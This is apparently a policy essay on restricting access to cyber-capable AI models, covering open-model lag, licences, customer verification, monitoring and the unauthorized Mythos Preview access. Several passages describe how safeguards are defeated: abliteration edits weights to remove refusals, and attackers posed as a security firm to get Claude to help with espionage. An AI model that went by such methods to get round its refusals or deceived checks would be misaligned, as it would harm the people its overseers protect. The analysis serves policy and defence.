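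The table applies their six-step test to an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In that interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can read the fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who don't have the update yet. The researchers gave this job to GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

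| Step | Applied to the patch gap in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals turn published fixes into attacks on people who use the browser |
| Assess the risk without open models | Experts could already do this, but it took them a lot of time |
| Assess existing defences | The browser installs updates automatically once they ship |
| Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent versions, at about $1,000 each, with no human input |
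| Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | The browser's makers could ship fixes sooner after publishing the code |
| State the uncertainties | The tests ran offline, and the researchers couldn't repeat the result on Chrome |

The exploits let an attacker read files from a Firefox user's computer if the user just visited a web page, and Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So the added risk looks real in this case, although a faster release process would remove much of it.

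In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time. They were much more worried about fake sexual images of real people, which were hard to defend against and which open image models had made far easier to produce. Their conclusion about software flaws is now out of date, but the marginal risk test has held up well, and it can support either releasing a model openly or restricting it.

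One weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. If each new open model is only 10% more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless by comparison, yet after five releases the danger has grown by about 60%. It is also hard to decide whose existing tools to count. When only vetted defenders have a powerful closed model, publishing an equally good one gives everyone else a capability they lacked, even though it doesn't advance the technology. A fair test has to compare the new model with what the likely attackers can already use.

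### How far behind open models are

A restriction on a closed model matters only until attackers can download an equally good model. Estimates of how long that takes differ, partly because people measure different abilities and count from different dates.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

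The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day and shrinks suddenly when somebody publishes a better open model. Quoting only the lag at release therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, instead give the average lag between January and late May, which was four months.

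For cybersecurity, the lag seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines results from several cybersecurity tests. The top open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). So in mid-October the best open model roughly matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

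But GLM-5.3 had been out since August. If Lee and Barry had counted up to its release, as Raschka does, they would have found a gap of roughly four or five months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result when it tested two earlier open models on specific hacking tasks and simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them level with closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

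These figures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions are harder to train for, as on public ones, though faulty hosting of the open models during private tests may explain some of the difference. The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays an estimate that it would be nine months if Chinese developers lost access to rented American chips and could no longer learn from the outputs of closed models.

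The time a gated model stays ahead of other developers' models should be counted from when the first approved users get it, which can be well before the public release. Anthropic gave its first partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it expected other developers to release comparable models within six to 12 months, according to the Australian trade magazine IDM. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on attacking the part of Chrome that runs web code, and the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 56, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

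On that test, the restriction gave a head start of about four months. Mythos Preview was still five points ahead on Lee and Barry's broader index in October, so the head start was longer for some kinds of work.

### What a head start is worth

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this progress that it is no longer possible to restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning people. That may be true over a year or two, but restricting access for a few months can still give defenders the head start that Ee and Kraprayoon describe. The value of that head start depends on how much defenders get done before it ends.

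Suppose defenders need three months to find a flaw using the new model and write a fix, which customers then start installing. The table shows what share of machines would still be exposed when attackers get an equally good open model. The numbers are invented, and real patching is less regular.

| How fast customers install the fix | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
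| Half of the remaining machines every month | 100% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Half of the remaining machines every six months | 100% | 71% | 50% |

If the lag is three months, the head start ends before anyone has installed a patch. If it is six months, the head start protects most customers who patch quickly but fewer than a third of those who patch slowly. Web browsers are probably closer to the quick case, and hospital equipment and home routers to the slow one. Slow patching can therefore waste most of a head start, even if the provider chooses carefully who gets it.

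The Firefox experiment suggests this problem is worse, because an attacker doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaw. The published fix shows where it is, and an older open model may be able to exploit it. Defenders who use their head start to publish thousands of fixes therefore also show attackers where to look for thousands of flaws. Customers who install late can be in danger from the day the fix appears, rather than from the day a model as good as the defenders' does.

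Project Glasswing's partners certainly made use of their time, but it is less clear whether everyone else can keep up. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described an "onslaught" of critical disclosures, which people had begun to call Black October, and a steep rise in the number of known flaws. Lambert, who had been less worried before, read reports of overworked incident responders as a sign of "the system working". The reports could equally be a sign that defenders now find flaws faster than they can fix them.

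A short lag before open models catch up doesn't by itself make gating pointless. If an open model will be as good in four months, the restriction prevents only four months of misuse, but honest users also lose only four months of access, so the balance between the two stays about the same. A short lag does make an elaborate verification programme harder to justify, because there is less time to recover its fixed costs.

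### Why release is hard to limit afterwards

A provider can always publish a model later but can't undo a release. Doubt about the added harm is therefore a strong reason to wait, at least while further tests are likely to resolve it, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model forever.

Users can also remove an open model's refusals with a technique called abliteration. They compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers to find the pattern that goes with refusing. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, and by Kumari's account, it weakened the model's refusals but left it about as good at most normal tasks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless".

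Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But abliteration is a well-known technique, and supporters of open release don't generally deny that it works. They reply that the same freedom let Hugging Face investigate its break-in.

The developer also has no logs of what people do with a copy on a private server. The marginal-risk test requires evidence of harm, which open release makes harder to collect. A lack of known cases of harm is therefore less reassuring for an open model than for a hosted one.

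Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that the security firm Dream found attackers using open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use open tools, but not how much worse the tools made the attack.

Hardware requirements partly limit the misuse of large open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so most people would need a hosting company to run it, and that company could check its customers and monitor their requests. However, a criminal can choose the host with the weakest checks, and well-funded attackers can buy their own machines.

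### Licences and gated downloads

Some developers publish weights but try to limit how people use them. The least restrictive way to do this is a behavioural-use licence, which lets anyone download and change a model but forbids certain uses. The licence for BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, prohibits using the model to spread false information or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime.

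These licences spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face. The main family, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), covered 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Only the Apache licence, which doesn't restrict use, was more common.

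The count of 41,700 repositories with RAIL licences probably overstates how much developers care about misuse. Many of them may be variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion that inherited its RAIL licence, since image models were the most common type to carry one. RAIL falls to fourth place when licences are ranked by downloads, because some of the most popular models don't use it.

McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly every clause is a simple prohibition. The licences set rules for actual use and don't require an estimate of what a particular user will do. They rely on users to follow the rules, or on the developer to discover violations and take legal action.

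Licence terms that restrict use can work on a large company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. They do very little to stop a criminal, who is already breaking more serious laws. They also failed to stop a foreign military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's main research academy, had built a military tool on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

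A developer who gates a download on Hugging Face can ask people for their name, affiliation and planned use before they get the file, and then either approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone who fills in the form. With automatic approval, nobody checks the stated uses. Manual approval does gate access by use, but every approved user receives a complete copy of the model, which could then leak, as LLaMA did. Some licences even allow redistribution. Llama 2's does, so people could avoid Meta's form by downloading somebody else's copy.

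Gated downloads help developers keep records, discourage casual misuse and tell honest users what uses they consider acceptable, but they are a poor way to contain a dangerous capability.

A developer can also open a model in stages. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By the start of October anyone could download it. A staged release gives defenders a short head start without committing the developer to keep the model closed, although a few weeks won't help much with software that takes months to patch.

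### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice environments where it learned by trial and error, but kept the material that teaches general coding. This is open release limited by capability, because every user gets the same weakened model and nobody has to apply.

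To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the published one 81.0%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The filtering roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so a criminal who switches to the new one still gets a far better hacking tool. This is probably because a model that is good at coding can work out a lot about how to break code. Removing more of the hacking ability might require removing some of the coding ability, which is what most customers want.

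Filtering has one clear advantage over training a model to refuse, because a filtered model never fully learned the ability. Abliteration can uncover an ability by removing a refusal, but an attacker would have to teach the ability to a filtered model, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise. Moonshot's test doesn't show how much of each they would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

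Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. This is a marginal-risk rule with a generous baseline, since it allows the company to publish a model that equals the best restricted one, which most attackers can't access. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware, so the company may also have had the authorities in mind.

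For the security firm in the earlier example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a slightly worse tool than Moonshot could have offered, and the firm can't get the better one by providing evidence about its clients. The hospital will hardly notice the difference if it mainly wants to review its own code. The stranger gets the same model as the firm and the hospital, including the 81%.

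## Can a provider tell in advance who will misuse a model?

A provider that decides access by estimated use has to tell a real security firm from an impostor before either has used the model. Moonshot didn't have to do this when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The decision rule sets the highest acceptable misuse rate but doesn't help the provider estimate the actual rate.

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Most of the useful numbers come from researchers' tests of companies that make DNA to order, which have had a similar problem for longer. These tests suggest that a provider can confirm an honest person's identity fairly cheaply and accurately, but there is much less reason to think it can spot someone who has prepared to deceive it.

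### What a check establishes

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether DNA customers are who they claim to be, whether they belong to a real organisation that does this kind of work, and whether they have a good reason for a particular order. An AI provider faces the same questions, and each is harder to answer than the one before.

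| Evidence | What it establishes | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | A real person holds this document | They would worry about being traced |
| Business registration | The firm exists in law | It does the work it advertises |
| Testing certificate or credit for finding a flaw | Somebody there has the skill | They use the skill with permission |
| Report from a past test | The firm has probably done this work before | Its next job will be authorised too |
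| Description of planned work | Almost nothing | The purpose, if the applicant is honest |

Professional evidence, such as a certificate in offensive security, probably lowers the misuse rate, p. But the certificate also shows that its holder can break into systems, which raises H, the harm they could do if the provider has misjudged them.

Even checking who a customer is can be difficult. Carter and colleagues call email checks unreliable, partly because legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at a well-established university. Watchlists are also hard to use, because different people share a name and few countries publish a list that is easy to search. For sensitive orders, a supplier can add a video call or ask for a government ID. These checks make the customer's identity much more certain but don't establish the purpose of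 the order.

Suppliers judge a customer's purpose largely by what the customer writes, which is often just "research purposes". A signature from the institution's biosafety officer is better evidence, because someone closer to the project has reviewed it. But some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so a supplier that insisted on a signature would turn away good customers.

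### Criteria that applicants can copy

People who want a permissive model have a reason to imitate the users who are given access to one, and they can learn how from any criteria the provider publishes.

A criterion is informative only if honest applicants meet it more often than malicious ones. The check in the earlier example passed 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones, so passing it cut the odds of malice by a factor of 19. If the provider published its criteria and malicious applicants learned to meet them, so that half now passed, passing would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.9.

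How quickly this happens depends on how hard the criterion is to fake. Anyone can make up a description of defensive work. A business registration requires a fee and, for small firms that want Anthropic's middle tier, a year's wait. Earning credit for finding a real flaw takes skill, but the most dangerous criminals have that skill. I expect criteria to last longest if they require a second person to risk their reputation, such as a client or a biosafety officer who would have to join in the lie.

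A provider could keep its criteria secret. This would slow down people who imitate legitimate applicants, but it would also leave small honest firms guessing what to submit. Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak are in roughly this position.

Letting refused applicants try again also gives impostors more chances to get in. Anthropic allows refused applicants to reapply after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. But if an impostor had a 5% chance of getting in at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting in within ten attempts would be about 40%. A provider can keep that chance much lower by tracking past refusals.

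Checks also stop casual applicants more easily than well-funded states. A check that stops 95% of malicious applicants may therefore prevent much less than 95% of the expected harm.

### Tests of DNA suppliers

The best-known test went badly for the suppliers. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to buy pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. According to UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, the researchers lightly disguised the orders and tested screening practices as of October 2023.

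According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), an organisation that does no laboratory experiments ordered synthetic DNA from 38 companies, for delivery to an office with no laboratory. The customer should have looked odd, yet 36 of the companies shipped, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening their orders and customers. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls the purchase "surprisingly easy", even from companies that check orders.

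This result is damning for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how well suppliers judge customers. Suppliers usually investigate a customer closely only after their software flags the sequence. If the software missed a disguised order, the supplier may never have considered the address.

*Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes a test of DNA suppliers by an honest buyer. NIST makes reference materials for laboratory tests that detect viruses. In June 2025 it ordered DNA that included short stretches of the smallpox virus, then placed the same order with more suppliers, for twelve orders in all. Suppliers processed three without follow-up and asked at least some questions about the other nine.

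Nine out of 12 is far better than one out of 38, but the tests aren't comparable, because NIST was a legitimate customer and a supplier could reasonably skip the questions if it recognised the name. The NIST test shows that many suppliers now ask questions when an order looks sensitive, but we still don't know how often they would notice a false answer.

Suppliers can measure their screening of sequences much more precisely than their screening of customers. Each month NIST provides a set of 1,000 sequences, including 200 that a supplier should flag and 200 that it should pass. By July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75% of those it should have flagged. Nobody has a comparable test set for customers. Carter and colleagues think the standards for customer screening are still too unsettled for anyone to certify that a supplier meets them.

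### How accurate the checks are

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a set of known correct answers in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They built 41 profiles from real researchers around the world and gave each an imaginary order for a "sequence of concern", which could help somebody make a dangerous organism. Five AI models and two human experts then ran the customer checks.

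The screeners had to confirm where the customer worked, whether the institution did life-science research, whether it owned the customer's email domain, and whether either appeared on a sanctions list. They also had to find earlier work related to the order. (The researchers left out several other models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which often refused to do the screening on biosecurity grounds.)

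The best set-up was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases. It was right on 90.2% of the first four checks, compared with 89.0% for the experts, which is a tie in a sample this small. Screening each customer cost $1.18, including a person's review of the AI's report, compared with $14.04 for a person working alone. Cost is a major reason many suppliers don't screen properly, so the savings could matter more than the accuracy.

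The 90% accuracy applies to each check, and every customer gets four. If the errors were independent, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong result (1 − 0.902⁴ ≈ 34%). The share is probably smaller, because errors are likely to cluster on difficult customers. The AI set-ups also failed to raise a flag when they should have in 15% of email-domain checks on customers in China, compared with under 5% elsewhere. This often happened because an otherwise reputable researcher used a personal address.

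The bigger problem is that these customers weren't lying about who they were. Acelas and colleagues tried one fabricated profile as a side test. All ten AI set-ups noticed most of its warning signs, but eight accepted an invented institution as genuine. One profile can't give a reliable error rate, but this is the study's only result on deliberate deception.

Acelas and colleagues also didn't grade the most important decision, which was whether to ship, refuse or ask for more documents. Seven of the 41 profiles belonged to researchers with no record of work on dangerous sequences, which is the kind of mismatch between applicant and task that a provider wants to catch. The screeners reported what related work they could find, and a human reviewer then made the decision.

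A better design would vary both the customer and the order. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes such a project, in which different types of customers order sequences that differ in risk. It could show whether suppliers treat an unknown buyer with a harmless order differently from a respected buyer with a dangerous one. The same design would suit AI providers, with hospitals, security firms and strangers asking for help with different tasks.

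### False claims to AI providers and banks

Some attackers pose as security workers. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests, then used it to target about 30 organisations. A few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts.

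The group made this claim in conversation with the model, where lying is easy. So the case shows that capable attackers choose this disguise, but it does not show that they could pass a check of registrations and certificates. Anthropic also discovered the lie from the group's actions, as it did with the scientists behind the chikungunya proposal.

Banks' decades of experience checking customers are hard to translate into an error rate for AI providers. The nearest experiment I know of tested firms that set up companies for clients. International standards expect these firms to identify their clients much as banks do. In 2012 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman reported that they had emailed thousands of these firms, posing as people who wanted an untraceable company. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it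 didn't ask for any.

Most of those failures came from firms that didn't run the check. An AI provider that automates its ID checks can avoid this mistake, so the figures probably overstate how often it would let an unidentified person in. The figures are more relevant to schemes that rely on thousands of separate institutions to check ID.

### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. The scheme is modeled on the rules against money laundering and has three tiers instead of one decision at the start. Each tier should catch some of what the others miss.

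In Tier I, a researcher applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and that the proposed use is legitimate. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts. For a small protein model, almost any research institution might qualify. For a model that can design whole genomes, the host might accept only institutions with a strong record of oversight. The host also excludes people and organisations on government sanctions lists. An independent researcher has to find an institution willing to sponsor them.

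An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tool can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that nobody on a list could move to another host.

American rules on dangerous pathogens are a good precedent for this division of labour, because they combine federal background checks with day-to-day control by registered institutions. They show that laboratories can run such a system, but Feldman and colleagues don't give figures for how many malicious applicants it stops. A university knows its staff better than a software company does, but it also wants the tool. The threat of losing it gives administrators a reason to vet people carefully, but also to keep quiet if something goes wrong.

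In Tier II, software screens the outputs by comparing each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks dangerous and the user's declared purpose doesn't explain it, the host can freeze the output while a person investigates. Designs that resemble viral proteins are expected from someone developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer can let that work continue, but someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes would have to explain them.

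This tier has the most evidence, since the median supplier in NIST's monthly test catches nearly all the known sequences of concern. But the test covers sequences that experts already know how to classify. Feldman and colleagues point out that comparison with known pathogens inherently misses novel designs, and these tools are appealing because they can produce such designs.

In Tier III, the host watches over time for repeated flagged outputs, unusual patterns of access, and work that doesn't match the declared purpose. Enough warning signs trigger a review, and a person decides whether to suspend the account.

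The evidence is weakest on whether a provider can predict who will misuse a model. Feldman and colleagues haven't tested the tier, and they acknowledge that its thresholds need tuning and that a careful insider would be hard to detect. They note that banks monitor customers worldwide and still process huge numbers of payments. This is a fair argument that honest people can live with monitoring, but it leaves out how many money launderers the banks catch.

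This tier takes a lot of work because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has admitted 5 malicious users and about 95,000 honest ones, as in the worked example, and its monitoring flags 80% of the malicious users and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 4 malicious users and about 950 honest ones, so reviewers would have to clear more than 200 honest users for each malicious one they found.

If the reviewers got every case right, though, only one malicious user would remain among the 95,000. Access would then stay worthwhile until the added harm reached 95,000 times the benefit B, up from 19,000 times. This calculation leaves out the harm the other four did before anyone caught them, which could be most of the harm.

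Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-funded state could set up a front institution to gain access, and that the scheme can't control a model people run on their own machines. They expect the scheme to work best against lone actors. That would be useful, but Anthropic restricted biology largely because of its concern about state weapons programmes.

### Correcting a wrong estimate

Monitoring makes an applicant's stated purpose more useful because the provider can compare it with what the applicant does. In the approval email of September 2026, Anthropic warned that it would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke access if the activity didn't match the uses the applicant had described. An applicant who lied therefore has to keep their activity consistent with the lie, which limits what they can do with the model. This works only if the description is specific, since almost any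 activity could fit "research purposes".

A provider can't compare behaviour over time without a record of it, which is the main reason for Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data-extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that a single request may not reveal.

By default, Anthropic employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

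A month of records is long enough to reveal many cyberattacks, but probably too short to reveal a research project that advances by one question a week. Keeping records longer would help providers detect slow misuse, but would give users less privacy.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned in June that using the new models would override those agreements, with no way to opt out. According to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026), this was a particular problem for banks, healthcare providers and law firms, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

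Security firms have a further reason to worry, because a penetration tester's conversations with the model can amount to a list of weaknesses in its clients' defences, perhaps before anyone has fixed them. A thief who stole a month of those conversations would know which clients to attack and how.

At first, customers had to choose between this kind of privacy and a permissive model. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form for verification, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, although they could contact a sales representative. Anthropic still requires members of the Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, but now exempts internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

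According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these exemptions are temporary and Anthropic can withdraw them. Under an exemption, Anthropic's classifiers still check live requests, but the company gives up much of its ability to connect one request with another. This is a reasonable risk with a large bank, which is very unlikely to be malicious. However, a reputable customer's credentials can still be stolen. Anthropic has seen people misuse its models with credentials stolen from business customers, and it says this is hard to detect without monitoring.

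Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned replacement, which still keeps monitoring records but can leave them in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse across a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

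OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also keeps the content away from its staff. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full details of an alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August.

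Both designs should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to know about the misuse. They differ when the customer itself is misusing the model. If Anthropic's warnings go only to a front company, the people investigating the misuse may be responsible for it. OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, but it couldn't read the conversation to check whether the alert was a mistake. An honest red team, whose normal work resembles an attack, might therefore have to disclose client data to show that it had done nothing wrong.

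I think customer-held data is a sensible compromise for established companies with their own security staff. The case for letting the provider see the evidence is stronger for a small firm that the provider hardly knows, because the initial estimate is less certain and the firm may have nobody independent to review a warning.

### The missing misuse rates

No provider has published misuse rates for the applicants it approved and those it refused. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether a verification programme selects safer users or mainly people with better paperwork.

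If 1 in 10,000 approved users turned out to be malicious, compared with 1 in 100 of those the provider refused, the programme would be separating riskier applicants from safer ones. If the rate were about 1 in 1,000 in both groups, the checks would be excluding honest people without reducing the share of malicious users among those approved. Rates for each tier would show whether the extra documents for red-team access are worth requiring, and rates for each criterion would show which ones impostors had learned to meet.

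A provider can't observe what refused applicants would have done with the permissive version, but most of them can still use the ordinary one. The provider could have reviewers count the clearly malicious requests in a sample of blocked requests from approved and refused applicants, without telling the reviewers who had been approved. The comparison would be imperfect because some people behave better after a refusal and others switch to a different model.

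A provider could also publish simpler totals, such as how many people applied, how many it refused, how many refusals it later reversed, and how many approvals it revoked for misuse. Frequent reversals would suggest that it was refusing honest people. Few revocations could mean either good selection or poor monitoring.

The quickest way for a provider to learn whether impostors can get past its reviewers is to hire outsiders to submit fake applications. Esvelt's group ran a similar test on DNA suppliers. If the reviewers rejected all of 59 independent fakes, the provider could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar fakes would get through (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). Running this test is far easier than watching 3,000 approved partners for signs of misuse. The result would hold only for fakes about as good as the testers', so a provider worried about intelligence services would need to hire people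 who can imitate one.

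## Does a restriction hold after access is granted?

A provider could use fake applications to test whether it approves the wrong people, but not to learn what happens to the access it gives the right ones. Even if the security firm from the earlier example is real, its testers are honest, and it described its work accurately, the permissive version can still be used for something the provider never approved.

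### Four ways a correct estimate can fail

The most obvious failure is that someone steals a tester's login, or a tester lends it to a friend. An employee acting alone might also use a genuine account for private ends. The firm itself can change what it does after an honest application, for instance if a new owner moves it from testing clients' defences to selling break-in tools. It can also build a product on the model and pass access to its own unchecked customers.

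The decision rule can account for this by replacing the misuse rate p with roughly p + d, where d is the share of honest approvals that later lead to malicious use in one of these ways. In the worked example, the check reduced p to about 1 in 19,000, well below the limit of about 1 in 1,000 that applies when the added harm is 1,000 times the benefit. If thieves later got into 1 account in 500 (an invented figure), the combined rate would be about 1 in 490, or twice the limit. A perfect check on applicants would only improve this to 1 in 500.

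A provider in that position gains almost nothing by asking for more certificates. It would do better to work on d, which depends largely on how well customers protect their accounts and what their staff do.

### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for its Project Glasswing partners, a small group in a private online forum began using the model. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reached the model by using that person's credentials and an informed guess about its location.

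The group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays that the group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for attacks, and described its motive as curiosity. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence of activity beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

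None of these reports suggests that a Glasswing partner misused the model, so the breach isn't evidence that Anthropic misjudged Apple or Nvidia. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations by their expected use, but staff at a company it had hired for something else could also reach the model. Restricting access by organisation has to cover every organisation with a working login, including the provider's own suppliers.

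David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and each new partner added more. As with the LLaMA downloads, small individual risks add up. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing or lending their access, a programme with 5,000 users has a 99% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. But this leak came from a contractor, so it isn't evidence of how well the partners guarded their accounts.

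Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. This is a guess, because the forum happened to have a contractor's employee among its members. A foreign intelligence service would have needed to find such a person too, although that is a large part of what intelligence services do.

The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it, two weeks after the launch. According to SiliconANGLE, it had avoided offensive tasks partly to escape detection, so monitoring may have deterred the use that Anthropic feared most. But monitoring for attacks won't detect an unapproved person doing ordinary work, and a more patient group could have waited to attack until it had a target worth the risk.

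At least Anthropic could cut the group off once it knew about it, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked.

### What export controls can teach

Governments have dealt with the diversion of physical goods for decades. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods with both capability-based and use-based rules. It keeps a list of goods defined by their technical features. For example, a chip above a certain performance level needs a licence for some destinations even if the buyer is reputable.

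Other rules depend on the buyer and the purpose. An exporter may need a licence for an ordinary, unlisted item if it knows the item will go into a missile or a chemical weapon, or if the recipient is on a list of restricted organisations. Exporters can't avoid this duty by ignoring warning signs, such as a customer who orders advanced equipment but doesn't seem to know what it does.

The technical list is easier to apply, because an engineer can measure a chip. The rules on use can stop harmful sales of ordinary goods that no sensible list would include, but how well they work depends on how well the exporter knows the customer. An exporter relies heavily on what the buyer declares, and officials can visit only some buyers after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be.

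Diversion of AI chips appears to be common. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that it is hard to tell what share of chips is diverted, but even the low estimate is a large number of chips.

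These figures are a better guide to published or leaked weights than to a hosted model, because a smuggled chip keeps working even if its maker learns it was smuggled.

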